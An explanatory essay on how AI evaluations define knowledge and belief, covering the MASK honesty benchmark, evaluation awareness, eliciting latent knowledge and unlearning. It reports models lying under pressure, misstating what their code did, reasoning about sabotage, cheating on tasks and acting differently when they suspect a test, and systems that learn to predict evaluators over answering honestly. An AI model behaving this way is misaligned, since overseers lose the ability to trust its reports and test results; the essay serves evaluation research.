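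After Open Character Training, Llama defended most of its character's false beliefs and denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. This makes it harder to decide whether the beliefs belong to the weights or only to the character. The answer depends partly on how the model behaves outside the role, but Sturgeon and colleagues kept the character's description in the prompt when they tested the fine-tuned models. If a model still defended the aether without that description, the belief would belong to the model in general, whereas if it gave up the claim, it would hold the belief only while playing Darwin.

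## How evaluations of AI models use knowledge and belief

Developers, governments and independent researchers test AI models and often report the results in mental terms, saying that a model lied, knew it was being tested, or forgot something its developers wanted to remove. Every such report relies on some definition of knowledge or belief, even if nobody states it. Because these definitions keep different common-sense principles about knowledge and belief, a model can count as believing something in one evaluation and not in another.

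### Telling a lie from a mistake

Suppose an AI assistant that works for a politician tells a journalist that fewer than 5% of Americans were poor in 2020, when the true rate was 11.4%. The assistant may have had the figure wrong, in which case better information would fix the problem. It may instead have had the right figure and given a false one to help the politician, and then better information would change nothing. The statement is the same either way, so evaluators need to know what the assistant believed as well as whether the statement was true.

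Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers often mistake tests of accuracy for tests of honesty, which makes better-informed models look more honest. Their test, MASK, compares what a model says under pressure with what it believes. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question without pressure to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They count a statement as a lie if it differs from this belief and the model intends its audience to accept it as true.

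MASK has 1,500 examples. For each one, the researchers give the model a prompt with an incentive to say something false, such as a request for a press statement that the truth would undermine. They also ask neutrally about the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no matters they add two indirect questions. Another language model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares the results. For the claim that the poverty rate was above 5%, which is true, the outcomes could include these:

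| Neutral answers | Statement under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always "above 5%" | "Below 5%" | A lie |
| Always "below 5%" | "Below 5%" | Honest but inaccurate |
| Always "below 5%" | "Above 5%" | A lie, although the statement is true |
| Sometimes one, sometimes the other | "Below 5%" | No belief, so no lie |

Ren and colleagues list rates for ten models. Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples, because models often avoided committing themselves. People who checked 150 examples by hand agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time.

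Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but lie more. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.87 between computation and accuracy and −0.60 between computation and honesty. The way MASK treats missing beliefs may explain part of the second result. Larger models answer consistently more often, so they have more beliefs to contradict. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on 50 of 100 examples and lies on 25, while a large model has them on 90 and lies on 36. The large model lies on more of the examples (36% against 25%) but contradicts a smaller share of its beliefs (40% against 50%). Ren and colleagues also calculate rates that leave out examples without a consistent belief, which avoids this problem.

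MASK's definition keeps the principles of sincere assertion and stability, and its indirect questions test inference to a small extent. Ren and colleagues say that a model that believes Paris is the capital of France would also use that belief when giving directions, but their test does not require a model to act on a belief or to revise it when evidence changes. With a definition that requires so little, a change of belief can be misclassified as a lie. For example, a prompt that described new research might persuade the model that the poverty rate was lower than it had believed. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts that claim to offer new evidence.

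Ren and colleagues could not remove a related problem by choosing prompts carefully. Smolin and Wilder found that a model can reach different conclusions in different conversations, so its neutral answer in one conversation may not reveal the state it was in when it made its statement in another. To check, Ren and colleagues followed GPT-4o's statements with a question intended to remove the pressure, asking whether what it had just said was true. Its answers agreed with their verdicts in 83.6% of the cases they had classed as clearly honest or clearly lies. The follow-up question tests for the belief in the same conversation as the statement, but it still only checks one statement against another.

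Another experiment suggests that the false statements were not all due to ignorance. When the researchers told Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta, to be honest, its honesty score rose by 12.2%. The instruction contained no facts about the questions, so it could not have corrected a mistake. However, the score counts every response that is not a lie as honest, so it may have risen because the model became more evasive.

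Lying also requires an intention to mislead. MASK builds this intention into its scenarios but does not test for it. Ren and colleagues found that models which preferred honest outcomes to dishonest ones, such as returning a lost wallet rather than forging a signature, tended to lie less. This is some evidence about what the models want, but it does not show whether a model intended to mislead when it wrote a particular press statement.

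Researchers have since used MASK to test ways of making models more honest. One paper, *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), notes that one category of examples has no neutral questions, because the prompt supplies the facts. For example, a company's private instructions to an assistant might say that a product is faulty and encourage it to tell customers otherwise. Here the evaluators assume that the model believes what it has read. This is usually reasonable, but it takes the principle about evidence for granted.

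Evaluators can sometimes instead compare a statement with the model's written reasoning from the same conversation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined cases in which a model had already reasoned about sabotaging a task and went on doing so. Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning didn't match its output in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models. If the written reasoning reflects what guided the model, reasoning that mentions sabotage followed by a report that the work is harmless is better evidence of a lie than a neutral answer given elsewhere.

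### Belief as acting as if something were true

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), define belief by what an agent does. Roughly, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would if it had observed that the proposition was true, and would act differently if it had observed that it was false. Let d be what the agent actually does, d(p) what it would do on observing that p is true, and d(not p) what it would do on observing that p is false. The agent believes p if

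d = d(p) and d(p) ≠ d(not p)

A delivery robot can cross a river by a bridge or by a slower ferry. It takes the bridge when it sees that the bridge is open, and the ferry when it sees that the bridge is closed. One day, fog keeps it from seeing the bridge, and it heads for the bridge anyway. By this definition, it believes that the bridge is open.

Ward and colleagues use the definition to define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one does not hold oneself. For example, the robot might tell a second robot that the bridge is closed, to keep the bridge for itself, and then drive across. An evaluator can tell from its route, without asking it a neutral question, that it did not believe what it said.

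This definition keeps the principles about evidence and action, which are the best candidates for the core of the belief role. It ignores degrees of confidence, and so it can attribute the wrong belief to a cautious agent. Suppose the robot thinks it 80% likely that the bridge is open. Heading for the bridge saves 10 minutes if it is open and wastes 60 if it is closed. The average result is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 minutes

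so the robot takes the ferry, exactly as it would if it had seen that the bridge was closed. The definition implies that it believes the bridge is closed, although it thinks the opposite four times as likely. If it then says that the bridge is probably open, an evaluator using the definition will wrongly call this dishonest. Varying the stakes would reveal the error, because the robot would head for the bridge if a closed one wasted only 20 minutes.

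Evaluators of coding agents can compare what a model says it did with what it did. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes solutions in which Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, claimed to have used slightly different numbers from those in its code. The differences affected what the programs did. Peralice at first believed the model's explanations and thought the automatic grader had raised a false alarm, but now calls the claims lying. To rule out the possibility that the model had forgotten the real numbers, an evaluator would have to show that it still had them available when it described its work.

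### Knowing which model it is

A model might know a lot about AI systems without knowing that it is one. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) calls a model situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognize which of these stages it is in, and knows that all this applies to itself. The paper illustrates the last condition with an example in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in the newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He now knows that Brad Pitt needs the medicine, but he will not look for it until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt.

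Berglund and colleagues make the behavioral definition more formal for use in testing. In their version, a model knows a fact if it answers yes to every wording of the question of whether the fact is true. This keeps the principles of sincere assertion and stability. Using different wordings is much better than asking once, because a model that has only memorized one sentence may fail when the wording changes.

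A model that agrees with everything also passes, because it says yes each time it is asked, in twenty different ways, whether it is in testing. It also says yes when asked whether it is in ordinary use, so evaluators can catch it by including questions to which the right answer is no. It is harder to catch a model that answers correctly but never uses the information. Such a model, like the man with amnesia before he makes the connection, might have every fact it needs to pass a safety test without applying any of them to itself.

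In another way, the definition is too strict, because a model fails it by giving a single wrong answer, while people ordinarily expect only that a belief tend to be stable. If a model answers each wording correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 100 wordings right is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

Berglund and colleagues tested whether models could use facts learned in training, which takes more than answering yes to a question. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots. One description said that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked the models how Latent AI's system would reply to a question about the weather. The prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, and the models could not reason in writing first. To succeed, a model had to combine the two facts and reply in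 German.

With ordinary fine-tuning, the models failed. They began to succeed when the researchers paraphrased each description many times, up to 300 in one experiment, though they succeeded only partly when they had to combine two facts. Larger models did better. Under the yes-answer definition, a model that could confirm every fact about Pangolin and still reply in English would know what Pangolin does, but that knowledge would not guide its behavior. Whether knowledge guides behavior matters more for safety tests, because a model can exploit what it has read about a test only by acting on it.

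### Considering, suspecting and knowing that it is a test

Berglund and colleagues studied situational awareness because a model might behave well in a test because it recognizes the test, then behave differently in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. One finding, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), is that in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation.

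Considering a possibility requires much less than knowing that it is true, so this does not show that the model knew in 96% of runs that AISI was testing it.

| Attitude | What it requires | What an evaluator would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Considering | The question comes up | "Could this be a test?" in the model's reasoning |
| Suspecting | The model gives "yes" substantial weight | A stated probability, or precautions in case it is a test |
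| Believing | The model relies on "yes" in deciding what to do | Choices that change when evidence of a test appears or disappears |
| Knowing | The belief is true, and the model has a reliable way of telling | The model seldom reaches the same conclusion in ordinary use |

The 96% figure belongs in the first row. A careful agent might raise the question in every run and mostly decide that the task was real, so the figure does not distinguish consideration from suspicion, or either from knowledge. Some models do write down a conclusion. 凤凰网 quotes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon stated outright that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

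Truth gives no help in separating these attitudes, because in a test any belief that it is a test is true. Suppose a model concluded that it was in a test in 96% of tests and also in 90% of ordinary conversations. Evaluators who watched only the tests would think it very perceptive. If one conversation in a hundred is a test, the probability that its conclusion is right would be

(0.01 × 0.96) / (0.01 × 0.96 + 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 0.011

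or about 1%. Such a model would be habitually suspicious and occasionally right, so it would fail the principle that someone who knows is not right by accident. To attribute knowledge, evaluators need to run the same measurement on ordinary use.

Anthropic used a richer measure for the same model. An investigator with tools for reading the network's internal activity reviewed transcripts of its behavior, and another model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that an internal sign of treating the situation as a test was connected to a concrete choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This measure still relies on the principle that beliefs guide action, but it can also detect awareness that the model never puts into words. The 43%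 and the 96% come from different tests, so the gap between them does not show how often consideration turned into belief.

Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little idea of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behavior. A model might refuse a harmful request more firmly because it suspected a test, or it might misbehave because it thought nothing real was at stake. Both would count toward the 43%, but they have opposite implications for how safe the model is in use.

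Researchers at OpenAI found that the effect of a model believing it is being evaluated depends on what else it believes. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest in the models that most often named the wrong purpose for a test. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved them substantially in the other.

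On a functionalist account, a belief affects behavior only in combination with desires and other beliefs. A model that believes it is being tested and wants to do well also needs a belief about what the test rewards to act on that desire. So if the words "this is a test" don't change a model's behavior, that doesn't show that the model doesn't believe it is being tested.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

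If a model knows things that its developers do not, they would like it to answer honestly when they ask about them. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of training a model to do this "eliciting latent knowledge", where "latent" means hidden from the people who ask. This is difficult because developers normally train a model by rewarding good answers, and they can reward only what they can judge.

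*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes the problem precise with the example of an AI weather reporter. The system answers questions about the weather and receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, which its developers can also see. Neither the developers nor the system can observe directly whether the sun is shining, but sunshine affects the measurements, so the system may be able to infer it. The system's beliefs take the form of a model of how weather variables affect one another, with a probability for each variable's possible values.

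An answer is honest, by the definition in that work, if it is the value the system considers most probable given what it observes. For a question about Y, the answer y is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations)

where P is the system's own probability. If it gives sunshine 60%, rain 20% and fog 20%, the honest answer is that the sun is shining. The definition keeps the principles about evidence and inference, and it describes belief independently of what the system says, which a definition of honesty has to do. But it is a definition of an honest best guess. If the probabilities were 40% for sunshine and 30% each for rain and fog, "the sun is shining" would still count as honest, although the system would think it probably false. By the traditional definition, saying so flatly in order to convince someone could be a lie.

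An answer that is honest in this sense can still be false. A football referee may honestly give a wrong decision because a usually accurate linesman made a mistake, or because he wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. If a system is capable enough and has enough information, its best guesses are always right, so its honest answers are the true ones. One simple plan is therefore to reward true answers and hope that the system becomes honest.

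The plan can fail even if the developers never reward a wrong answer. Suppose they judge answers about sunshine by assuming that warm, dry days are sunny, and this assumption is correct throughout training. One possible system reports its own best guess, while another reports what it predicts the developers would conclude.

| Situation | Sun shining? | Developers' conclusion | Honest system | System that predicts the developers |
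|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: warm and dry | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: cold and wet | No | No | "No" | "No" |
| Later: warm and dry, with thick smoke | No | Yes | "No" | "Yes" |

In training, the two systems give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so the rewards cannot favor either one. Their answers differ only later, when smoke hides the sun. The honest system infers from unusual measurements that the sun is hidden, and it answers no. The other system can make the same inference and still answer yes, because the developers would answer yes.

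The theorem generalizes the example. It concerns training methods that could produce any system that earns the highest possible reward in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some other situation, such a method may produce a system that predicts the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the system can learn, every fully capable system learns to predict the evaluator, since that earns more reward than honesty.

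Both results are idealized. The framework assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the system is never wrong about what it observes. Real networks also fall short of the perfect performance that the theorem describes. The first result shows that correct feedback does not guarantee an honest system, but it does not estimate how often training would fail to produce one. Perhaps ordinary training tends to produce honest systems because honesty is simpler than keeping track of what evaluators would think, or perhaps the reverse is true.

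Developers could avoid this problem by using a method that is not indifferent, such as rewarding a system according to a probe of its internal states. But training on the probe could make the probe unreliable, since the network might learn to score well on it without becoming honest.

The theorem also shows that a definition of belief based only on a system's answers can make the system look mistaken when it isn't. The system that predicts its developers says "yes" about the smoky day in every wording, with or without pressure. By a definition like the one in MASK, it believes that the sun is shining, so it is honest but mistaken. Its developers would then try to teach it more about smoke, which it already understands. Only a definition that includes how else the system uses its information could distinguish it from a system that is really mistaken. For example, if it also controlled solar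 panels and switched to batteries on the smoky day, its behavior would contradict its answer.

### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge from a model, such as instructions for making a dangerous virus, by training it further. This process is called unlearning. If the model then answers questions on the subject no better than chance, they may report that it no longer knows the material. This definition of knowledge keeps only the principle of assertion and applies it in reverse, inferring a lack of knowledge from a lack of correct answers. If the definition leaves out too much, developers may release a model from which someone can quickly recover what they thought was gone.

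Researchers can test whether unlearning removed information from a model by measuring how quickly the model relearns it. Suppose a model first needed 10,000 training examples to learn a set of facts, and after unlearning needs only 50 to answer correctly again. The information may have stayed in the weights, and unlearning may only have stopped the model from using it in its answers. But 50 examples might also be enough for a model that never learned these facts and knows a lot of related biology, so the test needs such a model as a control.

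Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only makes them harder to access in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained models on some of the facts that were supposed to have been removed, then asked about others that nobody could guess from those. For facts learned in their original training, the models recovered 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy. The retraining data did not contain the answers, so the answers must have come from the weights.

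It is less clear whether such a model knew the facts in the meantime. People relearn a forgotten language faster than they first learned it, but someone who cannot order a coffee in Portuguese does not currently know the language. However, a person who hears a few words and finds that the rest come back may reasonably say that they knew them all along. A stored state that guides nothing the model does, on any question or task, lacks the core of the belief role, so it is not a belief at that time and therefore not knowledge. It would have a better claim to be a belief if it still influenced other tasks, such as choosing laboratory equipment.

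For safety, whether a model counts as knowing something matters less than how much effort it would take to recover the knowledge. A model could fail to know how to make a virus now, but know after an hour of retraining on harmless examples. A developer who keeps the weights private might accept that, but one who publishes them has to assume that somebody will do the retraining.

### Whether reports should drop mental words

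Since these definitions are easy to stretch, evaluators could avoid words like "lied" and "knew". They could write that a model's output under pressure differed from its output under neutral prompts, which is true if the measurements are right. Readers who see "lied" or "knew" may assume much more than the evaluators tested, such as a persistent motive, shame or a plan. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges that ascribing beliefs to artificial agents is controversial and may encourage people to think of them as human.

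Saying that a model is ignorant or lying lets us predict its behavior in ways that describing its outputs alone does not. Suppose a model states a false poverty rate. If it is ignorant, it should give the same figure to a politician's friend and to an opponent, and correct information should change its answer. If it is lying, its answer should depend on who is listening, and it may already use the right figure when it calculates a budget. Someone who reports only that two outputs differed has not said which pattern to expect. If they also list all the expected effects, they have described much of the role of a belief without calling it one.

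This reply works only when the evidence supports the predictions. The MASK results combine several questions, a consistency check and some self-reports, so "lied" tells readers more than "gave different outputs", though it sometimes implies too much. For the 96% figure, "its reasoning raised the possibility of a test" is the better description because it covers everything the figure shows. "It knew" would add a prediction about how the model behaves outside tests, which the figure cannot support.

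Evaluators can compromise by reporting the measurement first, then the attribution of knowledge or belief along with the principles they tested. This mostly answers the objection about motives and shame, because readers can see that they tested for neither. It also makes it harder for a developer to switch between definitions, provided the evaluators choose theirs before they see the results.

### One finding in thin and rich terms

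In an experiment, peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

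| Question | Thin report | Rich report |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Fable 5.2 cheats less in tests | In one environment, it took a shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it |
| What does the model believe? | It knows when someone is testing it | With the sentence, it tends to act as if someone is examining its behavior; without it, it often does not |
| How did it find out? | Not stated | The prompt told it |
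| Which principles did the experiment test? | Not stated | Response to evidence and guidance of action, with a single wording |

The experiment supports nearly the opposite of the thin report. Both versions of the task were tests. If the model had already recognized this in every run and acted on it, the extra sentence would have given it no new information about being tested and should have changed little. The fall of 27 percentage points suggests that in at least a quarter of the runs without the sentence, the model was not acting on a belief that someone was measuring its behavior. The sentence also stated what the benchmark measured, which Hsu and Arnesen found can matter more than learning that it is in a test.

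The definition from Ward and colleagues compares what an agent does with what it would do on learning that a proposition is true and on learning that it is false, but peralice's chart covers only the first comparison. Researchers could add a third set of runs in which they tell the model that it is doing real work for a customer. If it then cheated in about 34% of runs, its usual behavior would match its behavior when it takes a task to be real. If it cheated in 60%, its usual rate would be about halfway between the rates in the other two sets of runs, as one would expect from a model that suspects a test in some runs and not in others, or that is unsure in all of them.
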